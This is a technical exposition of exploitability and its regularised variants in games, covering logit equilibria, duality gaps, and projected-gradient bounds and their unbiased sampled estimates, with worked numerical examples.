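In a two-player zero-sum game, let f(x_1, x_2) be the payoff to player 1, which player 2 pays. The duality gap is

max over z_1 of f(z_1, x_2) − min over z_2 of f(x_1, z_2).

Adding and subtracting f(x_1, x_2) splits the duality gap into the two players' gains from deviating, so the gap is NashConv. *Which Nash Equilibrium?* (2026) splits it at the value of the game instead. The first part is then how much player 2's strategy can lose beyond the value, and the second is the same for player 1's strategy. This gives each strategy its own score, in line with the original meaning of exploitability in zero-sum games. The players' gains from deviating can differ from these scores, although the total is the same.

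Cen, Wei and Chi define the regularised duality gap by replacing f with f + τS(x_1) − τS(x_2). By the same calculation, this gap equals the sum of the regularised gains, which is τ times the sum of the two divergences from the soft best responses. "Regularized exploitability" can also mean a gap of this kind. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) uses the term for a regularised gap function in symmetric zero-sum games, and averages the result over the contexts in which agents are compared.

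In zero-sum games, the regularised duality gap also bounds the distance to the logit equilibrium x*, which is unique. If each player k switches from x_k to x*_k while the other stays at x, the two players make regularised gains that may be positive or negative. Because one player's payoff is the negative of the other's, these gains add up to the total regularised loss when each player instead switches from x*_k to x_k while the other stays at x*. By the KL identity, that total is τ[KL(x_1‖x*_1) + KL(x_2‖x*_2)]. The gap uses the best possible deviations, so it is at least this large. For example, if the gap is 0.001 at τ = 0.1, the two KL divergences add up to at most 0.01.

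To obtain an ordinary duality gap of at most ε, Cen, Wei and Chi set τ = ε/(4(ln M + ln N)), where M and N are the numbers of actions, and stop when the regularised gap is at most ε/2. Adding the left-hand inequality for both players shows that twice this temperature is enough. With 100 actions each and ε = 0.01, τ can be 0.00054 rather than 0.00027. Their bound on the number of steps is roughly proportional to 1/τ, so doubling τ roughly halves the bound.

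### How fast logit equilibria approach Nash equilibria

The guarantee τ ln m might be much too pessimistic. In *Tight rates of approximation of mixed Nash equilibria by entropy regularization*, Nguyen, Iverson and colleagues (2026) settle this question up to constant factors for two-player zero-sum games. They measure how far a QRE is from equilibrium by its Nikaido–Isoda error. This must be the error in the original payoffs, since the regularised version is zero at every QRE, so their rates are for NashConv, or equivalently the ordinary duality gap. They state the rates in terms of the inverse temperature β = 1/τ.

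For finite games, the worst-case error is of order τ(ln M + ln N). Adding the two players' guarantees gives the upper bound, and a simple game shows that the logarithmic factors are unavoidable. Suppose one of Row's M actions gives Row τ ln M more than each of the others, whatever Column does. In the logit equilibrium, each of the M − 1 inferior actions is 1/M times as likely as the best one, so Row plays an inferior action almost half the time and loses almost ½τ ln M on average. Giving Column one action among N that is better than the rest by τ ln N adds almost ½τ ln N. The game can be made zero-sum by letting Row's payoff be a term that depends only on Row's action minus a term that depends only on Column's.

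Nguyen and colleagues also reduce the worst case to two problems, one for each player. Each problem is to determine how closely a distribution with weights exp(payoff/τ) concentrates on the best payoffs.

With two actions, the exact worst case is easy to find. If the worse action has probability y in a logit equilibrium, its payoff is τ ln((1 − y)/y) lower, so the player could gain

τy ln((1 − y)/y).

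This is largest at y = 0.218, where it is 0.278τ, well below the general guarantee of 0.693τ. The running game comes close to this worst case because Column's probability of L tends to 0.2 as τ goes to 0. The exploitability of its logit equilibrium is 0.065 at τ = 0.25, 0.028 at τ = 0.1 and 0.014 at τ = 0.05, and the ratio of exploitability to τ tends to 0.277.

A worst-case rate considers the worst game at each temperature separately, so exploitability in a fixed game can fall much faster as τ decreases. If defecting always gives a payoff 1 higher than cooperating, each player can gain 1/(1 + e^(1/τ)) by deviating from the logit equilibrium. At τ = 0.1 this gain is 0.000045, whereas the bound τ ln 2 is 0.069.

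In a continuous game, players choose from a continuum of actions, such as points on a circle, so m is infinite and the bound τ ln m is useless. *On the Convergence of Min-Max Langevin Dynamics and Algorithm* (2024) extends QRE to such games by letting each player choose a probability density and adding the density's entropy to the payoff. Nguyen and colleagues give rates for two classes of continuous zero-sum games, where the two players' action spaces have dimensions d_x and d_y.

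| Class of game | Error of the QRE in original payoffs |
|---|---|
| Finite, M × N actions | Order τ(ln M + ln N), tight |
| Payoffs α-Hölder continuous on a torus | At least order (d_x + d_y)τ/α, and at most that times ln(L/τ) |
| Smooth payoffs, sparse non-degenerate Nash equilibrium | (d_x + d_y)τ/2 plus a term of order τ², tight |

A payoff is α-Hölder continuous if moving an action by a distance r changes the payoff by at most Lr^α, so a small α allows sharp peaks. It is not known whether the extra logarithm in the second row is necessary. In the third row, "sparse" means each player mixes over a few isolated points. The result holds for each game in that class, not only for the worst one.

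Suppose a player's payoff has a single peak in d dimensions and falls by r^α at distance r from it. The logit density is proportional to exp(−r^α/τ), and its average loss in payoff is dτ/α. A smaller α makes the peak sharper, which narrows the region of good payoffs and increases the loss. Smooth peaks are quadratic, so α = 2 and the loss is dτ/2. If two players each choose a point on a circle, d = 1 for each player, so their total error at τ = 0.01 is about 0.01, no matter how finely one divides the circle.

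Sparse Nash equilibria also produce the most extreme reversal between the two measures. A strategy that puts all its probability on finitely many points has a differential entropy of minus infinity, and its divergence from any density is infinite. Such an equilibrium therefore has zero exploitability but infinite regularised exploitability at every positive temperature, even though the QRE approaches it in ordinary payoffs.

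### Penalties that leave Nash equilibria in place

Goktas and Greenwald use the name "regularized exploitability" for a different quantity. They add no entropy to the players' utilities. Instead, they penalise the squared distance between the current profile x and the deviation z:

φ_α(x) = max over z of Σ_k [u_k(z_k, x_−k) − u_k(x)] − (α/2)‖z − x‖².

A player who does not move incurs no penalty, so φ_α is never negative. It is zero at a Nash equilibrium, where no deviation gains anything, and positive everywhere else. To see why it is positive, suppose a player with a concave payoff could gain g by moving to another strategy. Moving a fraction t of the way gains at least tg, while the penalty is proportional to t², so the gain exceeds the penalty when t is small enough. Goktas and Greenwald attribute this result to von Heusinger and Kanzow. The original version covers games in which one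 player's choice can restrict what the others may do, and ordinary games are a special case.

In the running game, with α = 0.25, φ_α is 0.125 for uniform play, 0.057 for the logit equilibrium at τ = 0.25, and 0 for the Nash equilibrium. Ordinary exploitability ranks them in the same order.

The penalty also removes the kink at the equilibrium. With p held at 0.5, the graph of exploitability is a V with its minimum at q = 0.2. With α = 0.25, φ_α is 1.5625(q − 0.2)² for q between 0 and 0.4, which has a smooth minimum at the same point. However, a small value of φ_α can understate how exploitable the strategies are. At q = 0.21, exploitability is 0.00625 but φ_α is only 0.00016. φ_α can also still be non-convex, and Goktas and Greenwald's algorithm based on it is in general only guaranteed to approach a stationary point.

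If the penalty were τKL(z_k‖x_k), it would be infinite for any deviation from a pure strategy. The measure would then be zero at every pure profile, including (U,R), where Row would do better by switching to D.

A penalty towards a fixed reference strategy r, with weight η, can also leave a Nash equilibrium in place, but only if r happens to be one. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) bounds the damage in zero-sum games when r is only approximately a Nash equilibrium. If the duality gap of r is ε and no payoff exceeds R in size, the equilibrium of the penalised game has an ordinary duality gap of at most

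ε + R√(4ε/η).

The bound holds because no player at the penalised equilibrium prefers to switch to r, which means the two divergences from r add up to at most ε/η. Pinsker's inequality then limits how much the payoffs can differ. The bound is rather loose. With ε = 0.01 and R = η = 1, it allows a gap of 0.21, although r itself has a gap of only 0.01.

This bound weakens as η falls, while the entropy guarantee strengthens as τ falls. With a reference strategy r, the corresponding guarantee is that each player can gain at most η ln(1/r_min), where r_min is the smallest probability in r. Some algorithms avoid choosing between a large and a small weight by replacing the reference with the latest equilibrium and solving again. *Which Nash Equilibrium?* describes the result as a sequence of QREs whose limit is a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

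### Reporting the two measures

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) recommends computing exploitability "against the unregularised game", even when players learn with an entropy bonus. This is right for claims about Nash equilibrium. But showing that an algorithm has found a logit equilibrium requires the regularised measure, because ordinary exploitability does not go to zero at such an equilibrium. Papers that use both measures should name the one they are reporting each time and state whether it is the largest gain or the sum of the gains.

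An experiment by Cen, Chen and Chi shows how much regularised exploitability and exploitability can differ. Four players with 20 actions each played potential games with random payoffs, and the results are averages over ten runs. The algorithm converged to a logit equilibrium faster at τ = 0.01 than at τ = 0.001, but at τ = 0.01 the entropy term stopped exploitability from improving further. Exploitability was much smaller at τ = 0.001. The guarantee τ ln 20 is 0.03 for τ = 0.01 and 0.003 for τ = 0.001.

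Convergence rates also depend on which measure is used. In zero-sum games on networks, where each player plays a separate two-player game with each neighbour, Ao and colleagues reduce regularised exploitability to ε in a number of steps proportional to ln(1/ε)/τ. To reduce exploitability to ε, τ has to shrink along with ε, so the number of steps grows like 1/ε, apart from logarithmic factors. For potential games, Cen, Chen and Chi prove a bound of order 1/(τ²ε²) on the number of steps needed to reduce the average regularised exploitability over the run to ε. For ordinary exploitability, the bound becomes 1/ε⁴. Making ε ten times smaller therefore multiplies the bound by 10,000 for exploitability, compared with 100 for regularised exploitability at a fixed temperature.

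A value of regularised exploitability is also meaningless without its temperature. Two fixed profiles of the running game illustrate this.

| τ | Uniform play | Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.017 | 0.193 |
| 0.25 | 0.065 | 0.048 |
| 0.1 | 0.121 | 0.019 |
| 0 (ordinary exploitability) | 0.188 | 0 |

As τ falls, the regularised exploitability of uniform play rises and that of the Nash equilibrium falls, so which is lower depends on the temperature. Many algorithms lower τ during a run, which changes the measure even if the players' strategies stay the same. The logit equilibrium for τ = 0.25 has a regularised exploitability of 0 at that temperature and 0.015 at τ = 0.1. A curve whose points use different temperatures can therefore rise while play gets closer to a Nash equilibrium. Recomputing every point at the same temperature, or plotting ordinary exploitability, avoids this problem.

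The temperature has to be stated with the payoff scale, because τ and regularised exploitability are both in units of payoff. Dividing regularised exploitability by τ removes the units and gives the largest KL divergence between a player's strategy and their soft best response. These divergences are still not comparable across temperatures, because the soft best responses depend on the temperature.

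## Bounding exploitability by the size of a gradient

In a finite game, the KL identity gives the exact regularised exploitability, but it requires the soft best response. That response has a simple formula only because expected payoffs are linear in a player's own strategy. Gemp and colleagues instead use the length of a gradient at the current strategy to bound how much a player can gain by changing strategy, which avoids computing a best response. Their bound holds for every concave utility, and samples of play give an unbiased estimate of the squared length.

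### The projected gradient

Let g be the gradient of player k's utility with respect to k's own strategy, with one entry per action. In a finite game without an entropy bonus, each entry is the expected payoff of that action, so Row's gradient under uniform play in the running game is (0.5, 0.125).

A player's probabilities must always add up to 1, so the projected gradient, Πg, leaves out the part of g that would change their total. On the simplex this means subtracting the mean of g's entries from each entry. For Row the mean is 0.3125, so Πg is (0.1875, −0.1875), and its length ‖Πg‖ is 0.265.

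The length of the unprojected gradient is a poor measure of how much a player can gain. At the Nash equilibrium, both of Row's actions have an expected payoff of 0.2, so g is (0.2, 0.2) and has length 0.283, although Row has nothing to gain and the projected gradient is zero. Adding 10 to all of Row's payoffs would increase the length of the unprojected gradient under uniform play from 0.52 to 14.6 without changing the projected gradient or how much Row can gain.

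### The linear bound

Suppose player k's utility is concave in k's own strategy, and let z be any strategy k might switch to. The proof has four steps.

1. A concave function lies on or below its tangents, so u_k(z, x_−k) − u_k(x) ≤ g·(z − x_k).
2. The entries of z and of x_k both add up to 1, so the entries of z − x_k add up to zero. Subtracting the mean from every entry of g therefore leaves the product unchanged, and g·(z − x_k) = Πg·(z − x_k).
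3. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the dot product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths, so Πg·(z − x_k) ≤ ‖Πg‖ ‖z − x_k‖.
4. Two points of the simplex are at most √2 apart. Their squared distance is ‖z‖² + ‖x_k‖² − 2z·x_k, in which each of the first two terms is at most 1 and z·x_k is never negative.

These steps hold for every z, including the best deviation, so

ε_k(x) ≤ √2 ‖Πg‖.

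For Row under uniform play, the bound is 0.375, twice the true gain of 0.1875. Step 1 is exact here because Row's payoff is linear, and step 3 is exact because with two actions both vectors lie along the same line. The whole error comes from step 4, which uses the distance across the entire simplex, √2, when Row can move only half that far. Replacing √2 with 0.707, the distance from uniform play to U, gives the true gain exactly. In any finite game, the bound for a player with two actions equals the difference between the two actions' payoffs, while the true gain is that difference multiplied by the probability of the worse action.

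With more actions, step 3 can also be loose. Suppose a player has 100 actions, of which half have payoff 1 and half have payoff 0. Every entry of Πg has size 0.5, so its length is 5 and the bound is 7.07, although the player can gain at most 1. The range of g, its largest entry minus its smallest, gives a tighter bound. A player can move at most one unit of probability between actions, and each unit moved gains at most the range, so the total gain cannot exceed the range. The range never exceeds √2‖Πg‖, because it is the inner product of g with a vector from one corner of the simplex to another, which has length √2. But the range has kinks where the best or worst action changes, whereas ‖Πg‖² is smooth and, in a finite game, a polynomial in the players' probabilities.

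A zero projected gradient therefore guarantees that a strategy is a best response. The converse holds if the strategy gives every action positive probability, because a short step along a non-zero Πg would then keep all probabilities positive and raise the player's utility. Gemp and colleagues prove this equivalence separately and base their method on it.

The proof does not require the feasible set to be the whole simplex. *Convex Markov Games* (Gemp, Haupt and colleagues, 2025) repeats it for the part of a simplex that satisfies further linear equations, a case needed for occupancy measures. The projection then removes more than the mean, but the set's diameter is still at most √2, so the constant stays the same.

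### Adding the entropy bonus

Entropy is concave, so adding it to a concave utility gives another concave utility and the same proof applies. If v_a is the expected payoff of action a, the gradient g^τ of the regularised utility in a finite game has entries

v_a − τ ln x_a − τ.

The last term is the same for every action, so the projection removes it. The result is

ε_k^τ(x) ≤ √2 ‖Πg^τ‖.

The right-hand side is zero exactly when v_a − τ ln x_a is the same for every action, that is, at the soft best response.

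A player's ordinary gain exceeds the regularised gain by at most τ ln m_k, where m_k is the number of player k's actions. Adding this temperature term gives a bound in the original payoffs:

ε_k(x) ≤ τ ln m_k + √2 ‖Πg^τ‖.

The table applies it to the running game at τ = 0.25, taking the larger of the two players' bounds.

| Profile | Gradient term | With τ ln 2 added | True exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
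| Uniform play | 0.375 | 0.548 | 0.188 |
| Logit equilibrium | 0 | 0.173 | 0.065 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.347 | 0.520 | 0 |

The bound is lowest at the logit equilibrium, and only a lower temperature brings the guarantee closer to zero.

The guarantee is vacuous at high temperatures. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, no player can gain more than 1 by deviating, but τ ln m exceeds 1 when τ is above 1.44 with two actions or 0.22 with 100. *Nash Equilibria via Stochastic Eigendecomposition* (2024), which applies the same gradient bound to a different entropy bonus, reports that its guarantee is vacuous at τ = 1 for payoffs between 0 and 1 and becomes useful only at low temperatures.

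### From one player to the whole profile

To score a whole profile, Gemp and colleagues combine the players' gradients into the projected-gradient loss,

L^τ(x) = Σ_k η_k ‖Πg_k^τ‖²,

where the η_k are positive weights. Without an entropy bonus, each weight is also a step size. If player k moves from x_k to x_k + η_kΠg_k while the others stay put, k's payoff in a finite game rises by exactly η_k‖Πg_k‖². The loss at zero temperature is therefore NashConv with every best response replaced by one gradient step. Under uniform play with weights of 1, Row's step raises p from 0.5 to 0.6875 and Row's payoff by 0.070. Column's projected gradient is zero, so 0.070 is also the loss.

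The weights set the scale of the loss. Without entropy, ‖Πg_k‖² is m_k times the variance of player k's action payoffs. This variance is at most 1/4 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so with n players, weights of 4/(n m_k) keep the loss between 0 and 1. For seven players with two actions each, these weights are 0.286, and a loss of 0.01 corresponds to 0.035 with weights of 1. The formulas below use weights of 1. For other weights, L^τ divided by the smallest weight takes the place of L^τ.

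No player's gradient is longer than √(L^τ), since its squared length is one term of the sum. The largest regularised gain is therefore at most √(2L^τ). By Cauchy-Schwarz, the lengths of the n gradients add up to at most √(nL^τ), so the bound on the sum of the gains is larger by a factor of √n. If m is the largest number of actions any player has, the bounds are as follows.

| Quantity | Upper bound |
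|---|---|
| Regularised exploitability | √(2L^τ) |
| Sum of the regularised gains | √(2nL^τ) |
| Exploitability | τ ln m + √(2L^τ) |
| NashConv | τ Σ_k ln m_k + √(2nL^τ) |

A simple game shows that the bound on NashConv needs the factor √n. Suppose each of n players has two actions, one of which pays d more than the other whatever the other players do, and every player plays the worse one. At zero temperature, each projected gradient has length d/√2, so the loss L is nd²/2. NashConv is nd, which equals √(2nL), so no smaller factor would work. If only one player makes this mistake and the others are indifferent between their actions, the largest gain is d, which equals √(2L). The bound on exploitability, which does not need √n, is therefore also the best possible.

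Gemp and colleagues' bound on exploitability includes √n because they bound the sum of the gains, which is also how they get their temperature term. *Convex Markov Games* uses the maximum for the temperature term but the sum for the gradients, so its bound also includes √n. This choice can determine whether the bound is useful. With seven players, two actions each, τ = 0.1 and a loss of 0.0001, the bound in the table is 0.084. Keeping √n raises it to 0.107, and using the sum for both terms raises it to 0.523, more than half the payoff scale.

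### Utilities that are not concave

The first step of the proof fails if a utility is not concave. Consider a player with two actions whose utility is

u = (x_1 − 1/2)².

At the uniform strategy, the gradient is zero, so the formula would give a bound of zero, but the player can gain 1/4 by moving to either pure strategy. The uniform strategy is the worst one available, and we cannot distinguish it from the best using the gradient alone.

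A weak entropy bonus does not solve the problem. At τ = 0.25, the projected gradient at the uniform strategy is still zero, and the formula with the temperature term gives 0.173, which is below the true gain of 0.25. The regularised utility is concave only when τ is at least 0.5, because the second derivative of u is 2 and that of the entropy is −4 where it curves least. The guarantee is then valid, but the temperature term alone is at least 0.347, which is more than the player could gain from any strategy.

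Finite games avoid this difficulty. In other games, a player's utility must be concave in that player's own strategy, but it need not be smooth or jointly concave in all players' strategies. Gemp and colleagues point out that the bound extends to concave utilities with kinks if a subgradient replaces the gradient. A subgradient is the slope of any line or plane that touches the graph at the given point and never goes below it. The choice of subgradient can change the bound a great deal. If u = −|x_1 − 1/2|, the uniform strategy is optimal, and every slope from −1 to 1 is a subgradient there. A slope of 0 gives a bound of 0, whereas a slope of 1 gives a bound of 1.

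### Pure equilibria at zero temperature

Without entropy, the loss is zero only where each player's actions all have the same expected payoff. It is therefore positive at any Nash equilibrium where some player has an action strictly worse than the ones they play. In a prisoner's dilemma where defecting always yields 1 more than cooperating, each player's projected gradient is (0.5, −0.5) at every profile. The loss is 1 everywhere, so it does not distinguish mutual defection, the only equilibrium, from any other profile. At mutual defection, the gradient still points towards more defection, even though each player already defects with probability 1.

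An entropy bonus moves the equilibrium into the interior of the simplex. At τ = 0.25, the loss is zero when both players defect with probability 0.982. At that point, the bound on exploitability is 0.173, while the true exploitability is 0.018. *Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking in Non-Monotone Games over the Simplex* uses logit equilibria for the same reason, to capture Nash equilibria on the boundary as well as in the interior.

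Gemp and colleagues demonstrate the effect in an artificial game with seven players and two actions, considering only profiles where everyone plays the same strategy. Exploitability appears to have five zeros among these profiles. The loss at zero temperature identifies four of them but not the pure equilibrium, while the regularised loss identifies all five.

Another remedy is to ignore the part of the gradient that the boundary blocks. Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng (2022), in *Tight Last-Iterate Convergence of the Extragradient and the Optimistic Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm*, call the length of what remains the tangent residual. *Parameter-Free Non-Ergodic Extragradient Algorithms for Solving Monotone Variational Inequalities* (2026) likens it to the steepest descent in a feasible direction, which becomes the steepest ascent for a player maximising utility. At mutual defection no feasible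 direction raises either player's payoff, so the tangent residual is zero.

The linear bound still holds with this shorter vector. The part of the gradient that the boundary blocks forms an angle of at least 90 degrees with every feasible deviation, so leaving it out can only increase the product in step 1. Cai and colleagues use such a bound to study the extragradient method, in which players take a trial step, recompute their gradients there and use those gradients to update from where they started. For a class of problems that includes two-player zero-sum games, they prove that the tangent residual never increases from one update to the next and shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T over T updates. The bound gives the same rate for the duality gap, although the gap can rise between updates.

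A drawback of the tangent residual is that it jumps at the boundary. If a player in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates with probability 10⁻¹² instead of 0, no direction is blocked any more and the residual returns from 0 to 0.707. *Descending Everest, Part III* (2026) gives a similar example in one dimension and compares the tangent residual with the projection residual, which is computed by taking a gradient step of size γ, moving to the nearest feasible point, and dividing the distance from the start by γ. The projection residual changes continuously. In a finite game, γ times its square is never more than NashConv, so a large residual shows that NashConv is large too. However, finding the nearest feasible point is a nonlinear operation, so estimating this residual from samples introduces bias.

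### Quadratic bounds from the curvature of entropy

The linear bound uses only the fact that the regularised utility lies below its tangents. Entropy also curves away from them at a known rate, and using this gives a sharper bound. In a finite game, for any deviation z,

u_k^τ(z, x_−k) − u_k^τ(x) = g^τ·(z − x_k) − τKL(z‖x_k).

Write d for z − x_k and ‖d‖₁ for the sum of the absolute values of its entries. By Pinsker's inequality, KL(z‖x_k) is at least ½‖d‖₁², so

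u_k^τ(z, x_−k) − u_k^τ(x) ≤ Πg^τ·d − (τ/2)‖d‖₁².

This property is called strong concavity. *Averaged Mirror Descent and Dual Gradient Methods* (2026) likewise obtains it from Pinsker's inequality. *An algorithm for variable density sampling with block-constrained acquisition* (2013) and *Structured Prediction with Projection Oracles* (2019) prove it from second derivatives instead. The second derivative of negative entropy in direction d is Σ d_a²/x_a, which is at least ‖d‖₁² by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, because the probabilities x_a sum to 1.

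The first quadratic bound measures the deviation by its ordinary length s = ‖d‖, which is never more than ‖d‖₁. The gain is then at most ‖Πg^τ‖s − τs²/2. This expression is largest at s = ‖Πg^τ‖/τ, which gives

ε_k^τ(x) ≤ ‖Πg^τ‖² / (2τ).

Garrigos and Gower (2023), in *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods*, prove the same inequality for minimising any strongly convex function. They show that it can also hold for functions that are not convex, such as t² + 3 sin²(t), whose height above its minimum is at most a constant multiple of its squared slope.

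A second bound comes from keeping ‖d‖₁ throughout. Let R be the range of g^τ. A deviation moves a total probability of ½‖d‖₁ from some actions to others, and each unit moved adds at most R to the product g^τ·d. With s now standing for ‖d‖₁, the gain is at most Rs/2 − τs²/2. The maximum is at s = R/(2τ), so

ε_k^τ(x) ≤ R² / (8τ).

The same result follows from a general inequality in *A Unified Convergence Analysis of First Order Convex Optimization Methods* (2021), which pairs each norm of the deviation with the dual norm of the gradient. For ‖d‖₁, the dual norm is the largest absolute entry of the gradient. Subtracting the midpoint between the highest and lowest entries from every entry reduces this norm to R/2 without changing the gradient's product with d.

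At the Nash equilibrium of the running game, L and R give Column the same payoff, but Column plays L with probability 0.2. With τ = 0.25, the entropy bonus makes the gradient's entry for L larger than its entry for R by 0.25 ln 4, or about 0.347.

| Column's regularised gain | Value |
|---|---|
| Linear bound, √2‖Πg^τ‖ | 0.347 |
| Quadratic bound from the length, ‖Πg^τ‖²/(2τ) | 0.120 |
| Quadratic bound from the range, R²/(8τ) | 0.060 |
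| True value | 0.048 |

The bound from the length is twice the bound from the range because its derivation doesn't use the constraint that the entries of d sum to zero. For such vectors, ‖d‖₁² is at least 2‖d‖², which improves the bound from the length to ‖Πg^τ‖²/(4τ), or 0.060 here. With two actions this equals the bound from the range, R²/(8τ), and with more actions the bound from the range is never larger than the improved bound.

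The improved bound also avoids the factor √n. Summed over the players, the regularised gains are at most L^τ/(4τ), with weights of 1, for any number of players. Near a logit equilibrium, this bound is much smaller than the linear one, because halving every gradient divides it by four.

A quadratic bound can let an algorithm stop earlier than the linear bound does. Suppose each player has two actions and the aim is an exploitability of at most 0.1. Allowing 0.05 for the temperature term sets τ at 0.072 and leaves 0.05 for the regularised gain. The linear bound guarantees a gain this small only when every player's projected gradient has norm at most 0.035, whereas ‖Πg^τ‖²/(4τ) guarantees it at 0.120. The quadratic bounds divide by τ, so they lose this advantage at low temperatures. The linear bound is tighter than ‖Πg^τ‖²/(4τ) when ‖Πg^τ‖ is more than 5.7 times τ.

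### Near the boundary

All these bounds can be far too high when a strategy gives some action almost no probability. Suppose a player has two actions with payoffs 1 and 0, and τ = 0.1. The soft best response plays the worse action with probability 0.000045. The table shows the effect of playing it more or less often.

| Probability of the worse action | Linear bound | R²/(8τ) | True regularised gain |
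|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.43 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.0044 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.15 | 0.029 | 0.0000020 |
| 10⁻¹² | 1.76 | 3.89 | 0.0000045 |

In the last row, the linear bound is almost 400,000 times the true gain. The player's strategy is very close to the soft best response, since both almost always choose the better action. But the slope of entropy depends on the logarithm of the worse action's probability, and ln 10⁻¹² is −27.6. The gradient therefore points strongly towards the worse action, although moving that way helps only until that action's probability reaches 0.000045. As the player's probability of choosing the worse action goes to zero, the linear bound grows without limit while the true gain stays below 0.000005.

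The KL identity explains the difference because it weights each logarithm ln(x_a/b_a) by x_a, where b_a is the probability of action a in the soft best response. A large logarithm therefore contributes little if the player almost never uses the action. The projected gradient contains the same logarithms, multiplied by −τ and with their unweighted mean subtracted, so an action with probability 10⁻¹² has the same weight as any other.

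A small loss therefore certifies a good profile, but a large loss does not condemn one. How much a large gradient shows depends on the smallest probability in the player's strategy, which we can call c. Suppose the player takes a step tΠg^τ. All probabilities stay non-negative if t‖Πg^τ‖ is at most c, and the KL divergence of the new strategy from the old one is at most t²‖Πg^τ‖²/c. The regularised payoff therefore rises by at least

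t‖Πg^τ‖² − τt²‖Πg^τ‖²/c.

If ‖Πg^τ‖ is at most 2τ, the player can choose t = c/(2τ), and the result combines with the improved upper bound to give

c‖Πg^τ‖²/(4τ) ≤ ε_k^τ(x) ≤ ‖Πg^τ‖²/(4τ).

For Column at the Nash equilibrium with τ = 0.25, c is 0.2, so the regularised gain lies between 0.012 and 0.060. If a player has two actions and neither has a probability below 0.1, the upper and lower bounds differ by at most a factor of ten. If one action has a probability of 10⁻¹², they differ by a factor of a trillion, and the size of the gradient is almost no evidence that the player could do better.

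## Estimating and minimising the gradient loss in finite games

Computing a projected gradient exactly requires averaging payoffs over every combination of actions. Seven players with 21 actions each have about 1.8 billion combinations, with seven payoffs in each. Sampling actions from the players' strategies and averaging the resulting payoffs takes less computation. The resulting estimates of the projected-gradient loss can be right on average, but estimates of exploitability are usually too high.

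### Why sampling inflates exploitability

Exploitability depends on the highest of several expected payoffs. If each is a noisy estimate, the highest estimate tends to belong to an action whose payoff was overestimated. At the Nash equilibrium of the running game, U and D both give Row an expected payoff of 0.2. If we estimate these payoffs by drawing a single action for Column, we draw L with probability 0.2, and U looks best with a payoff of 1. We draw R with probability 0.8, and D looks best with 0.25. The higher payoff averages 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4, so Row appears to gain 0.2 by deviating when the true gain is zero. Column's apparent gain is 0.5, because one of Column's actions yields 1 against whatever single action we draw for Row. The estimate of NashConv at the exact equilibrium is therefore 0.7 on average.

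At (U,R) nothing is random, and the estimate is the correct 0.25. An algorithm that minimised this estimate would rank (U,R) above the equilibrium. In other games too, the expected value of a single-sample estimate is linear in each player's strategy, so some pure profile always minimises it, even if the game's only equilibrium is mixed.

The bias falls slowly as the number of samples grows. With 100 draws of Column's action, Row's apparent gain at the equilibrium is still 0.020 on average, and halving it takes about four times as many draws.

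Sampling can also hide the best action altogether. Gemp, Savani and colleagues, in *Sample-based Approximation of Nash in Large Many-Player Games via Gradient Descent*, give an example in which a player has three actions and the opponent plays each of two actions half the time. The first action always pays 0. The second pays 1 or −2 and the third pays −2 or 1, depending on the opponent, so both average −0.5. The first action is best, but it is never the best response to a single sampled action. A soft best response hides less. At τ = 1 its average over the samples gives the first action a probability of 0.26, and at τ = 10 a probability of 0.34, slightly more than either of the others. (The paper prints 0.42 for τ = 10, which the softmax formula does not give.)

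### Two independent samples

Gemp and colleagues avoid the maximum. Each entry of a player's gradient is an expected payoff, so sampled actions give an unbiased estimate of the gradient. Projection is linear, so the projected estimate is also unbiased.

Squaring the length of a single sampled projected gradient would reintroduce the bias, because the mean of a square is larger than the square of the mean whenever there is noise. The dot product of the projected gradients from two independent samples averages to the true squared length, because the mean of a product of independent quantities is the product of their means.

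For Row at the Nash equilibrium, a draw of L gives the payoffs (1, 0) and the projected gradient (0.5, −0.5). A draw of R gives the payoffs (0, 0.25) and the projected gradient (−0.125, 0.125).

| Two draws of Column's action | Probability | Dot product |
|---|---|---|
| L both times | 0.04 | 0.5 |
| L once and R once | 0.32 | −0.125 |
| R both times | 0.64 | 0.03125 |

The average is 0.02 − 0.04 + 0.02 = 0, which is correct because Row is indifferent. Using the same draw twice would give 0.125 on average. Under uniform play, the two-sample average is 0.070, again the true value, while using the same draw twice gives 0.266. Individual two-sample estimates can be negative, although the loss is never negative.

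The gradient of an entropy bonus depends only on the player's own strategy, so the program computes it exactly and adds it to both samples.

This argument fails for other measures of distance from equilibrium. One older loss projects onto the simplex after a gradient step, which causes the same bias as in the projection residual. Another allows strategies outside the simplex with a penalty, but those are not probability distributions, so we cannot sample from them.

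The estimate of the loss is unbiased, but the resulting estimate of the bound on exploitability is biased because the bound contains the square root of the loss. In the example, a single pair of draws has a standard deviation of 0.125. Averaging 10,000 pairs reduces this to 0.00125, but an overestimate of that size would still put the linear bound at 0.05 for a player who cannot gain anything. Reducing 0.05 to 0.005 would take 10,000 times as many pairs.

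### What an estimate costs

Gemp and colleagues compare how many payoffs a program has to look up under three ways of estimating the gradient, in a game with n players who each have m actions.

| Estimator | Payoffs per estimate of the loss | With n = 7 and m = 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact average over all combinations | n × mⁿ | 12.6 billion |
| Sample the other players' actions | 2nm | 294 |
| Sample every player's action | 2n | 14 |

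In the second method, the program draws one action for each opponent and looks up the payoff of each of the player's own actions against those actions. In the third, it also picks one of the player's own actions uniformly at random, multiplies its payoff by m and sets every other entry of the gradient to zero.

The estimate that takes the least computation per sample is also the noisiest. Its possible range is m² times as wide as the second method's, or 441 times as wide with 21 actions. Under standard concentration bounds, the number of samples needed is proportional to the square of the range, and this increase far outweighs the 21-fold reduction in computation per sample. These are worst-case bounds, and the actual variance may be much smaller.

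### The shape of the loss

In a two-player game without entropy, each player's gradient is linear in the other's strategy, so the loss is a convex quadratic function. For the running game with weights of 1 it is

L = 2(p − 0.5)² + 0.78125(q − 0.2)²,

a smooth bowl with its lowest point at the Nash equilibrium and none of the kinks of exploitability.

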